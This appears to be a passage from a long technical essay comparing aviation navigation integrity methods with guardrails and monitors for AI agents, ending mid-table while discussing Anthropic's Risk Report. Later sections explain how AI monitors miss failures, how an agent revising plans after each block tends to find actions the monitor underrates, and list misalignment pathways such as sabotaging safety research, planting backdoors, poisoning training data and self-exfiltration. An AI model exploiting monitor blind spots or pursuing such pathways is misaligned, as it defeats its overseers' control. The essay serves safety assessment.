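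Whether a system meets this budget depends on how analysts treat conditions they are unsure of. Pullen and colleagues define average risk as the probability of an unsafe outcome after combining the probability distributions of everything unknown. They found no agreed definition of specific risk, so they wrote one. It is the probability of an unsafe outcome on the assumption that every credible event that somebody could have known about does occur, taking one such event at a time. In simplified form, if c stands for the conditions during an approach,

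average risk = Σ P(c) × P(unsafe | c)

specific risk = the largest P(unsafe | c) among the credible conditions

Analysts treat a type of failure as credible if its probability exceeds its share of the budget. They then assume it happens in the way most dangerous to the user, however unlikely that way is.

Suppose an ionospheric storm is under way during 1 in 1,000 approaches and raises the chance of an unsafe error from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. The average risk across all approaches is about 1 in 90 million, well within the budget, but the specific risk during a storm is 1 in 100,000, fifty times the budget.

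Walter and colleagues explain why the requirement applies to each approach. An airport should not have less safe service because an aircraft hundreds of miles away has a larger safety margin than it needs, and a system should not keep operating through a dangerous hour because the rest of the day is safe. This raises the reference class problem again, because a single approach has no failure rate of its own. They address it by imagining a large number of users under essentially identical conditions and requiring that no more than 1 in 10 million would have an error above the protection level.

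Someone still has to decide which conditions to hold fixed. Walter and colleagues allow averaging over conditions that are both rare, so they do not keep affecting the same user, and random, so nobody could have predicted them. An unlucky combination of electrical noise in the receiver meets both tests. The small errors from the shape of each ground antenna do not, because they stay the same from day to day. In some places these errors may all shift the position in the same direction, giving aircraft there the same error on every approach. Walter and colleagues advise treating them as if nearly all were at their worst and added together.

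### How cautious the bounds are

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the WAAS ground stations to check the protection levels. Each station calculates its position every second as an aircraft would, and the FAA compares the result with the station's surveyed position. These checks produced about 4.25 billion measurements between January 2004 and September 2010.

For each quarter, Pullen and colleagues found the largest error and divided the protection level at that time and place by the size of the error. The ratio averaged 5.38 for vertical errors and 5.21 for horizontal ones. In the third quarter of 2010, 95% of vertical errors were below 1.2 metres and the largest was 7 metres. The lowest protection levels were 10 to 15 metres, and levels as high as 40 metres were not uncommon.

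Consecutive measurements are not independent, because an error can last for a minute or more. Pullen and colleagues estimate that the 4.25 billion measurements are equivalent to between 28 million and 140 million independent ones. If errors exceeded the protection level exactly once in every 10 million independent measurements, there should have been between 3 and 14 such cases, and the largest errors should have been close to the protection level or above it.

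By the rule of three, 28 million independent measurements without an excessive error would support an upper bound of about 1 in 9 million, and 140 million would support 1 in 47 million. The data set is about the right size to test the claim of 1 in 10 million as an average. It is much too small to test that claim for severe ionospheric storms alone, because few of the measurements come from them. The bound for those storms rests on physical models and expert judgement.

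### The case against assuming the worst

Pullen and colleagues object first to the lost availability. In the single-airport landing system they describe, an extreme ionospheric disturbance could combine with other unlucky conditions to cause a 40-metre error. They put the probability at almost certainly below 1 in 10 billion per approach. The ground system must still guard against this combination because the disturbance itself is credible. It continually calculates the worst error each satellite arrangement could allow, and inflates its broadcast error bounds until the arrangements that could allow errors of more than 28 metres become unusable. In a 24-hour calculation for Newark airport, one of the bounds had to be at least doubled most of the time.

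They also argue that specific risk looks like a probability but includes a preference about how cautious to be. A train operator may be willing to accept more risk than an airline, but cannot tell how much of a worst-case figure is caution. With an average, each user can decide separately how cautious to be. An average also shows how much an extra sensor would reduce the risk, so the user can weigh the reduction against the sensor's price. Specific risk penalises any system that leaves out a sensor, because it treats the events that the sensor could have detected as certain to occur.

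Their remaining objection is that engineers spend so much effort on a few peculiar scenarios that they neglect other threats. Errors just above the limit are the hardest to detect, so they dominate the analysis, although an error ten times larger would be more dangerous. Analysts may also assume that hardware failures are independent and dismiss the chance of several at once. But ground receivers are similar or identical, so a fault in one can indicate the same fault in others, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs.

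Pullen and colleagues address these arguments to users outside aviation, and estimate that those who accept average risk could safely use protection levels two to five times smaller. For example, a boat entering a marina in San Diego could rely on a horizontal bound of 7 metres instead of 18. They call the figures preliminary because a formal change would require a new risk analysis. The smaller bound would also protect the boat less well during a severe storm.

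Aviation still uses specific risk partly because the approach grew out of fixed rules from a time when flying was more dangerous. Pullen and colleagues partly credit it with making air travel safer. Walter and colleagues' fairness argument also applies more strongly to airline passengers, who have no say in how much risk to accept, than to boat owners.

### After the receiver drops a satellite

Many receivers can also look for faults without help from the ground. If a receiver has signals from more satellites than it needs, it can check whether its measured distances to them agree and exclude one that appears faulty. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

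Wang and Ober (2009), in *On the Availability of Fault Detection and Exclusion*, compare two ways to assess the remaining risk. The expected risk can be calculated before a flight from models of the satellites. The real-time risk also accounts for what has happened inside the receiver. They show, in theory and in simulation, that the real-time risk is significantly higher than the expected risk after the receiver detects and excludes a faulty satellite.

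For example, suppose that a satellite fails during 1 in 10,000 approaches, and that the receiver then excludes the wrong satellite 1 time in 1,000. Averaged over all approaches, this adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is within the budget. But if every exclusion follows a real fault, a pilot whose receiver has just excluded a satellite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of relying on the faulty one, which is 5,000 times the budget.

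Most published monitoring methods at the time used only the expected risk. According to Wang and Ober, this is correct only if the requirement allows averaging over many operations. Excluding a satellite raises the risk but makes the receiver less likely to have to interrupt the approach. Joerger and Pervan later developed methods that account for this higher risk in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*.

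The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that has just blocked a suspicious instruction and carries on with the task. An attack was unlikely before the task began, but once the agent has found one, the risk that it has missed another part of the same attack may be far above average.

### What later standards require

Newer standards still use worst-case limits. ARAIM is an advanced form of receiver monitoring that uses several countries' satellites. The reference design from its technical group, the ARAIM TSG, keeps the 35-metre vertical limit and sets a horizontal limit of 40 metres. Workshop slides from ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, map the protection levels that ARAIM could provide if the probability of a fault is 1 in 100,000 for a satellite and 1 in 10,000 for a whole constellation. Such probabilities draw on the satellite operators' commitments and service history.

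Researchers are also trying to make bounds less conservative without weakening the safety requirement. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) argues that the usual normal distributions can give needlessly wide bounds for errors such as those in satellite clocks and orbits, which are large more often than a normal distribution predicts. It derives a tighter bound for these errors.

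The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) applies similar thinking to aircraft themselves. It deals with hidden failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Earlier rules allowed the FAA to certify an aeroplane in which a hidden failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophe. Once the hidden failure has occurred, every flight until somebody finds it is one failure away from catastrophe, even though the combination may be extremely rare when averaged over all flights. The new rule requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such catastrophes.

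### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a worst-case bound on the probability that an AI's action will cause harm. A guardrail checks each action before the AI takes it and rejects the action if harm is too likely. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, but a system can consider many theories of how the world works, each of which predicts a probability.

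The theories are like a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others could outvote that member. If it instead uses the highest predicted probability of harm, the true probability cannot exceed that prediction. But a large enough committee will include someone who predicts disaster from any action, so the guardrail considers only theories that are plausible given the data.

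A theory's plausibility is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its probability before any data multiplied by the probability that it gave to the data. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories about what will happen if an agent deletes a certain backup:

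| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The backup is a duplicate | 60% | 0.1% |
| The backup is out of date | 30% | 1% |
| Somebody may still need the backup | 9% | 5% |
| The backup is the only copy | 1% | 90% |

The average prediction is 1.7%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and bounds the risk at 5%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all four and the bound is 90%. With α = 0.2, it keeps only the first two, and the bound is 1%, which is lower than the average. A worst-case bound can therefore be less cautious than the average over all the theories if the guardrail excludes too many of them.

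The theorem says how small α must be. Let p be the probability that the true theory had before any data, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the bound fails. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every time,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The proof uses the fact that, although data can make the true theory look improbable for a while, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. This holds for the same reason that Kotte's imaginary gamblers rarely multiply their money many times over in a game that does not favour them. If the true theory's probability never falls that low, it always stays above α. Since the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always passes the test for being kept, so the highest prediction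 among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

This result holds even while the agent's own actions change the data it sees, because it does not require the observations to be independent. Bengio and colleagues also give a version for independent observations from a fixed distribution. That version needs no α, because it uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. In the example, this version would use the theory that the backup is the only copy.

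Both versions assume that the true theory is among those considered and started with a nonzero probability. They also assume that the system can calculate the posterior probabilities, which is impossible to do exactly for theories rich enough to describe the real world. The developers need a source of data about harm, though they do not have to write down a rule that defines it. Choosing α also requires some idea of p, which is likely to be smaller the more theories a system considers. If the true theory started at 1 in a billion, a 95% guarantee would require α below 1 in 20 billion, and the guardrail would have to take some extremely improbable theories into account.

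### Ten arms and an explosion

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, called arms, and receives a reward. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and an arm's average reward is the number of features it has from a hidden list. The agent knows each arm's features but must infer the list from the rewards, which vary randomly around their averages.

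If a reward is above a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent is therefore drawn towards the most dangerous arms, as a company might be tempted by profits that conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and varied the rejection threshold C, the highest estimated probability of an explosion at which the guardrail still allowed an arm.

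One guardrail, included for comparison, used the true probability of an explosion, which would be unknown in practice. It nearly eliminated deaths when the threshold was low enough. At C = 0.1, deaths were still frequent because small risks accumulate. A series of 25 choices with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. A guardrail that averaged over all the theories had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and generally earned less than the one that used the true probability.

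The worst-case guardrail's results depended strongly on α. The guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was close to 0, so deaths were rare and reward was low, but it rejected few arms when α was close to 1, and deaths were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, though it sometimes had both more deaths and less reward. The version for independent data was about as cautious as this one with a very small α, even though the data in this game are not independent.

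There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. Above about 1 in 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate run of 10,000 episodes without a guardrail, for the larger values of α, the estimates were too high far more often than the theorem promised, but most of these overestimates were for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led to an underestimate. As with conformal coverage, the high success rate over all actions did not hold for the dangerous ones.

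The experiment shows that caution can greatly reduce the agent's performance, even in a game where the agent can check all 1,024 theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems because some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They also warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

The guardrail has the attractive property that it can reject even the first attempt to tamper with records of harm. Two theories might differ only in whether "harm" means that harm has occurred or that somebody has recorded it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so both remain under consideration if α is small enough. The guardrail can then reject the tampering if the first theory also treats it as harm.

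### A threshold for each answer and one for the whole deployment

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a broader safety argument from LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded. It describes an AI system called the Predictor, which only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training rewards the Predictor for agreeing with the Bayesian posterior, and never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. The aim is a system with no goals of its own that can serve as a guardrail for other systems.

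The Predictor also checks its own answers. Before releasing one, the system asks it for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The increase in risk is

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it. The system withholds the answer if this increase is α or more. (This α is a limit on added risk, unlike the α of the 2024 paper.) For small probabilities, the formula measures relative change. A doubling adds about 0.69, whether the risk goes from 1 in a million to 2 in a million or from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The estimate is an average over theories, so this guardrail does not use the most pessimistic theory as the 2024 one did. It relies on a conservative choice of α instead.

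A second threshold, A_safe, limits how much the whole deployment may raise the probability of harm, compared with a system that withholds every answer. Many small increases can add up to more than A_safe, even if each answer stays below α. Even a perfect Predictor could exceed A_safe, and according to the paper, developers must check or assume that it would not.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded deployment exceeds A_safe:

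P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, among all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce. Loss measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The proof applies the limit at each level of loss and averages over the levels. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in a million.

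This probability is taken over possible training runs, so the theorem does not bound the risk of any particular answer. The per-answer check has no guarantee of its own against an ordinary mistake.

The argument that R is tiny depends on the kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and suppose this takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of the 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate emotional dependence, could produce thousands of the errors together, so the real share could be far larger.

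The theorem covers harm that requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones, such as a Predictor with a hidden goal might make. It does not cover harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or computing power. For example, the Predictor might wrongly believe that a second copy of a backup exists and let an agent delete the only copy. The theorem also excludes deliberate misuse, malicious inputs, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. And it measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, which may not contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

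### Who decides what is credible

For WAAS, a panel of specialists from government, industry and universities wrote the list of credible conditions. The FAA set up the panel after doubts arose about the original design in late 1999. For each threat, the panel had to describe its nature, size and likelihood, and show that the system kept its risk within its share of the budget. The list included a mismatch between two parts of a satellite's signal that had occurred on other satellite signals but had never been seen on the main civilian GPS signal. In its first two years, the panel changed several parts of the system that it could not show to be safe enough.

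The 2024 guardrail has no written list of threats. The data and α determine which theories count, so the guardrail could in principle respond to a danger that no expert had thought of. But people still choose the theories and their starting probabilities, and the guarantee fails if the true theory is not among them. Outside engineers can read and criticise a list of threats to satellite signals, but nobody could do the same with a vast set of theories stored in a neural network. In the LawZero design, people must name the harm to avoid, and the Predictor infers how it might happen.

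Both methods assume that refusing is safe. A pilot who cannot use one landing approach can usually fly another or divert, though Pullen and colleagues note that widespread loss of availability could itself make the airspace less safe. The LawZero paper measures risk against withholding every answer, and says that situations in which withholding is dangerous need a separate analysis. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had never started or had finished.

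The greatest difference is in what can be measured. A ground station measures the actual error in metres, so every second of normal operation shows how far the error is below the protection level. Engineers learned without waiting for an accident that the bounds were about five times the largest errors. But the outcome of one action by an AI agent does not show how risky the action was. In the bandit experiment, the researchers could compare the bounds with the true probabilities only because they had built the game.

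The LawZero argument has no such test yet. It is theoretical, and according to its paper, nobody can compute C or R in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search could not establish the claim, because the argument requires a share far too small to measure by sampling.

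## How single decisions add up to a deployment

Even if an operator could guarantee that none of an agent's actions carries more than a 1 in a million risk of failure, an agent taking a million actions a day could still fail once a day on average, or 365 times a year. The LawZero design therefore has a second threshold for the deployment as a whole.

### Adding up the risks

The expected number of failures is the sum of the risks of all the actions:

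expected failures = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

This holds even if the actions depend on one another, as long as each r is the action's overall probability of failure. The chance of at least one failure is harder to work out, because it depends on how the failures cluster. In every row below, each of the million actions has a risk of 1 in a million:

| How the failures cluster | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one in a day |
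|---|---|---|
| Exactly one action fails every day, at random | 1 | 100% |
| Actions fail independently | 1 | 63% |
| Actions come in tasks of 100 that fail or succeed together | 1 | 1% |
| All million actions fail together or none do | 1 | 1 in a million |

An operator who doesn't know how failures cluster across decisions can conclude only that the chance of at least one failure is no lower than the largest single risk and no higher than the sum of all the risks.

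If each failure costs a few thousand dollars, the operator can budget for the expected number. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters more. To keep that chance below 1% a year without assuming anything about how failures cluster, the operator would need to limit the risk of each action to about 1 in 37 billion. By the rule of three, testers would need about 110 billion failure-free actions to support the claim that even the average risk is that low.

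### Testing the monitor on failures

Operators can add a monitor that checks each action before it runs. The number of failures that get through is then the agent's number of failures times the monitor's miss rate, which is itself a failure rate, measured over the agent's failures. Suppose a monitor catches all 300 failures in a test. By the rule of three, its miss rate is at most 1% at 95% confidence. Of the agent's ten failures a day, at most 0.1 would then get through, or about 36 a year.

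To show directly that the guarded agent fails at most once in 10 million actions, testers would need 30 million actions without a failure. The monitor test uses only 300 cases because every case in it is a failure, while failures are rare in an ordinary test.

These 300 failures, like the 99 recorded failures in the conformal example, must be typical of real ones. The agent takes 30 days to produce that many. Testers who cannot wait can write or provoke failures themselves, but the 1% then applies only to failures of those kinds. Suppose two of the ten daily failures are of a kind missing from the test, and the monitor misses 90% of them. About 1.8 failures of this kind then get through each day, or about 660 a year, without changing the test result.

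A robot experiment shows how large this effect can be. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful purposes to instructions for ordinary kitchen tasks in a simulator. Three guard models flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the purpose bluntly, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases. The measured miss rate would therefore have been 2% to 8% in a test that used only blunt instructions, and at least 94% in one that used only implied harm. The study is small, with five tasks and 51 instructions at each level of bluntness, but the gap is far too wide to be chance.

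### Reviews and false alarms

A monitor could catch every failure by flagging every action, so its miss rate means little without its rate of false alarms. Suppose it flags 2% of the agent's 10,000 irreversible actions. People then have 200 actions a day to review, and about ten of them (5%) are real failures. If it flagged 2% of all one million actions, people would have 20,000 to review for the same ten failures, and only one flag in 2,000 would be real.

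Lowering the miss rate usually means more false alarms. Karne and Balaji's guards had thresholds set on ordinary chat messages, so the researchers also tried thresholds set on harmless robot instructions. When the guards flagged 1% to 3% of those instructions, the robot still completed 50% to 90% of the implied-harm tasks unflagged. To bring that share below 50%, most guards had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions. At that rate, the agent's irreversible actions alone would require about 1,000 reviews a day.

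Reviewers miss failures too. If they approve one in ten of the real failures that reach them, about one a day gets through, ten times as many as the monitor misses. Reducing the monitor's misses would then make little difference. Reviewers who see 19 false alarms for every real failure may also become less careful than they were in a test with a higher share of real failures.

### When the agent and its monitor fail together

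Multiplying the agent's failures by the monitor's miss rate gives the failures that go uncaught, if the miss rate is the share of the agent's own failures that the monitor lets through. If testers measure the miss rate on other cases, the product can be far too low, because the inputs that confuse the agent may also confuse the monitor.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 irreversible actions are hard and 9,000 are easy. Nine of the ten daily failures are among the hard actions. The monitor misses half of the failures among hard actions and 1% of those among easy ones. If testers plant failures at random among all the actions, they will measure a miss rate of 5.9% and predict that 0.59 failures a day will get through. The actual number getting through each day is 9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.01, or about 4.5.

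Eckhardt and Lee's theory describes the same problem for two separately written programs, A and B. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula from earlier work:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Assessors who know only how often each program fails cannot calculate how often both fail together, because they do not know the covariance.

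Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, provide some evidence of such dependence. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) first tested guards on 324 single actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly. Its published precision and F1 score imply that it labelled about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe. GPT 5.1 labelled 63% of all the actions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 60% correctly.

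The researchers then tested the best guard with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the agent 45 tasks with harmless instructions and modified the settings so that a tempting shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the agent can either delete only that or also delete unrelated browsing history. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely (37.8%). With the guard, it completed 15 unsafely (33.3%). The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

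If the guard had stopped 69% of the 17 unsafe runs, only about five would have remained. The comparison is rough, partly because most of the unsafe actions in the first test came from a model that the researchers had asked to propose them. On actions from the modified tasks, the guards were only 43% to 57% accurate. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that hazards that mislead agents are also hard for guards to recognise. The agent and the guard came from different companies, so using another developer's model was not enough to avoid the problem. These models date from late 2025. Newer guards may do better, but newer agents may also make subtler mistakes.

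### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system uses no software and is much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design is perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever prevent it from shutting down the reactor.

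Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, which here is an occasion when the reactor must shut down. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
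2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. The right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. Someone who learned of it would know nothing new about whether this particular demand is hard for A. The first factor in step 3 is therefore just pA.

The result is

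P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in a million. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The two factors are different kinds of probability. A's failure rate is the fraction of demands on which it fails. For B, Littlewood and Rushby imagine all the programs that the same development process might have produced, and pB is the share that are imperfect. The B channel that engineers install is either perfect or not, and if it is imperfect, the system could fail on as many as 1 in 1,000 demands for as long as it runs.

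Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* that a program's chance of running without failure for any length of time is at least the probability that it is perfect. If B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system ever fails is at most 1 in 1,000, however many demands it meets. A limit above zero on the risk of each action cannot give such a guarantee, because the permitted risks add up with every action.

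In practice, assessors do not know pA or pB, and evidence about one can affect their beliefs about the other. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then B may be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for all such common causes and assuming that both channels then fail for certain. The bound becomes approximately

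C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessors' own probabilities. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, works through an example with C at 1 in 100,000, a limit from the British nuclear industry, and the other two at 1 in 1,000. The total is 1.1 in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly help.

The value of PB depends on judgement. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the argument to failures per hour and apply it to programs that must finish their calculations on time. For a simple program with good analysis tools and thorough tests, they think an assessor could justify a probability of imperfection below 1 in 1,000, and possibly below 1 in 10,000. As a reason for caution, they cite a method for analysing message delays in cars'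 internal networks. Researchers "proved" it correct in 1994, and manufacturers used it for at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in 2007.

### Could a learned monitor qualify?

A monitor trained on examples, like the guards in *OSGuard*, cannot serve as channel B in this argument. Its operators know it makes mistakes, so pB is 1 and the bound is no better than the agent's own failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby's rule requires developers to replace the whole of channel B if a test reveals even one failure in it.

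Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", which means a failure rate of at most some tiny number ε. If pB is now the probability that channel B falls short of this standard, then

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

This seems more promising for a learned monitor, because testers can gather evidence of a very low failure rate. In one of the paper's examples, ε is 1 in a million, and the assessor is confident that at least 22% of programs developed in the same way are perfect. The upper bound on pB is still 74% after 100,000 tests without a failure, but it falls to about 1 in 7,000 after 10 million.

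But the calculation works only because the assessor gave some probability to perfection beforehand. Without that, the worst case is that the monitor's failure rate is just above ε, and such a monitor would pass the tests almost as often as one with a failure rate just below ε. Nobody has good reason to think a large neural network that judges free text might be perfect.

A small program outside the model is a better candidate for proof. It could refuse to delete a backup unless it had verified that a second copy existed, or refuse any payment above a fixed amount. Engineers might be able to prove that such a program does what they specified. The proof would cover only those properties, so the agent could still make a small payment to the wrong person. The operator would also have to make sure the agent had no other way to delete backups or pay people.

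### Dividing a risk budget among stages

Some systems pass work along a chain of models. A cheap model answers first, and if its confidence is too low, the question goes to a more expensive one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine guarantees for the stages into one for the whole chain.

They measure each stage by its contribution to the system's risk, which is the probability that a random question gets a wrong answer accepted at that stage. Like Bai and Jin's marginal risk, this is an average over all questions, and not only over those that the stage accepts. Since at most one stage accepts each question, the contributions add up exactly to the system's risk. The developer can therefore split the overall budget α into stage budgets that add up to α. Each stage has its own set of n test questions, on which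 it accepts m wrong answers, and it passes if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its budget

The system goes into use only if every stage passes. The expected risk is then at most α, even if the models tend to make the same mistakes, because the method adds risks rather than multiplying them. The method therefore suits dividing risk among alternative paths, but it doesn't lower the calculated risk when a second model checks the first one's answers.

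In the experiments, which used three small models and three standard question sets, the lowest overall budgets that passed were very large, at 30%, 35% and 40%. At a budget of 45%, a stage accepted a wrong answer to between 17% and 35% of questions. On all three sets, the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified chain. If a budget of 1 in 1,000 were split equally among three stages, each stage would have to go through at least 2,999 test questions without accepting a wrong answer.

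The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in answers that no stage is confident enough to accept. In that case, the system still returns its most confident answer but counts any error in it as zero loss. This happened with at most 1% of questions in the main tests, but a chain that rejected every answer would get a perfect score. The method also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions.

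### Choosing the lowest score

An agent often has several ways to do a task. If it chooses the one with the lowest risk score, it will tend to pick actions whose risk the monitor has underestimated as well as actions that are safe, because both get low scores.

Suppose there are ten actions, each with a true risk of 1%. The monitor's estimates are right on average, but each is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, independently of the others. The lowest score will be 0.5% unless all ten are 1.5%, which happens one time in 1,024. If the system always takes the lowest-scored action, the operator will expect about half as many failures as actually occur.

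A calibrated monitor would avoid this error, since it would have learned to score all these actions at 1%. But calibration is not enough if the agent searches for actions that pass. Suppose that 99% of the actions a monitor scores at 1 in 10,000 are harmless, and the other 1% have a true risk of 1%. The score is calibrated, because the average risk is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the agent takes on a task that it cannot do harmlessly, and revises its plan each time the monitor blocks it. Any version that finally gets the low score must be one of the actions with a 1% risk, a hundred times its score. In the *OSGuard* experiment, the guard explained why it had blocked an action, and the agent could try again twice. More attempts, or training that rewards the agent for passing the monitor, would make the problem worse.

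Choosing among monitors has the same effect. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 failures in a test. If a developer tries 20 such monitors, each on its own 300 failures, there is a 63% chance that at least one catches all of them. Reporting only that one would make the 95% confidence meaningless.

The remedy is to choose first and test the choice on new data. Sun and colleagues use one set of questions to design candidate systems, another to choose between them, and separate sets to certify the chosen system. They note that their guarantee does not cover a developer who tries several risk budgets and picks one that passes. For an agent that keeps revising its actions, the new data must include actions revised by the same process.

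### No perfect guard for every policy

Better engineering could reduce many of these errors, but for some policies it cannot remove them all. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a language model that can produce any finite string of text. They prove that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

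An algorithm that decides whether the policy forbids a string could itself serve as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids a string by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always succeeds because the model can produce any string.

No algorithm can perfectly enforce some natural policies, such as forbidding every program that would ever delete a backup. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs it and deletes a backup if it finishes. A perfect guard would have to determine whether the computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every computation. For such a policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted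 outputs.

The theorem sets no minimum for a guard's average error rate, because the infinitely many errors could all be on strings that almost never occur. It also does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, because a perfect guard then exists in principle, although it might be impractical to find or run.

It also does not rule out perfect control of specified actions. A monitor that observes every action a program takes, and can stop each one, can block every deletion without predicting what the program will do. Such a simple check might qualify as Littlewood and Rushby's second channel. But if the policy forbids only mistaken deletions, someone must first define a mistake in terms the monitor can check.

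Amer and colleagues recommend that policies defined by meaning or effect include a tolerated error rate for a specified distribution of use and a specified adversary. The adversary matters because attackers look for outputs that the guard misjudges, however rare these are in ordinary use. If attackers request 1 in 10,000 of the agent's million daily actions, and half of those requests get past the guard, the agent carries out 50 harmful actions a day, even if the guard makes no mistakes on anyone else's requests.

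## What frontier model assurance rests on

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report covers the models that existed on July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that was slightly more capable overall. It deals with three dangers: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses a formula to express the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

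### A formula filled with words

The formula concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model could deliberately do safety research badly, plant a backdoor in code, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself to outside computers.

Anthropic then distinguishes three kinds of misalignment that could arise by accident in training. Some is already known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, which means that it affects the model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only on particular inputs. For each kind,

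expected harm = (chance that the model is misaligned in this way) × (harm if nothing stops it) × (chance that safeguards fail)

and the total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic fills in the factors as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
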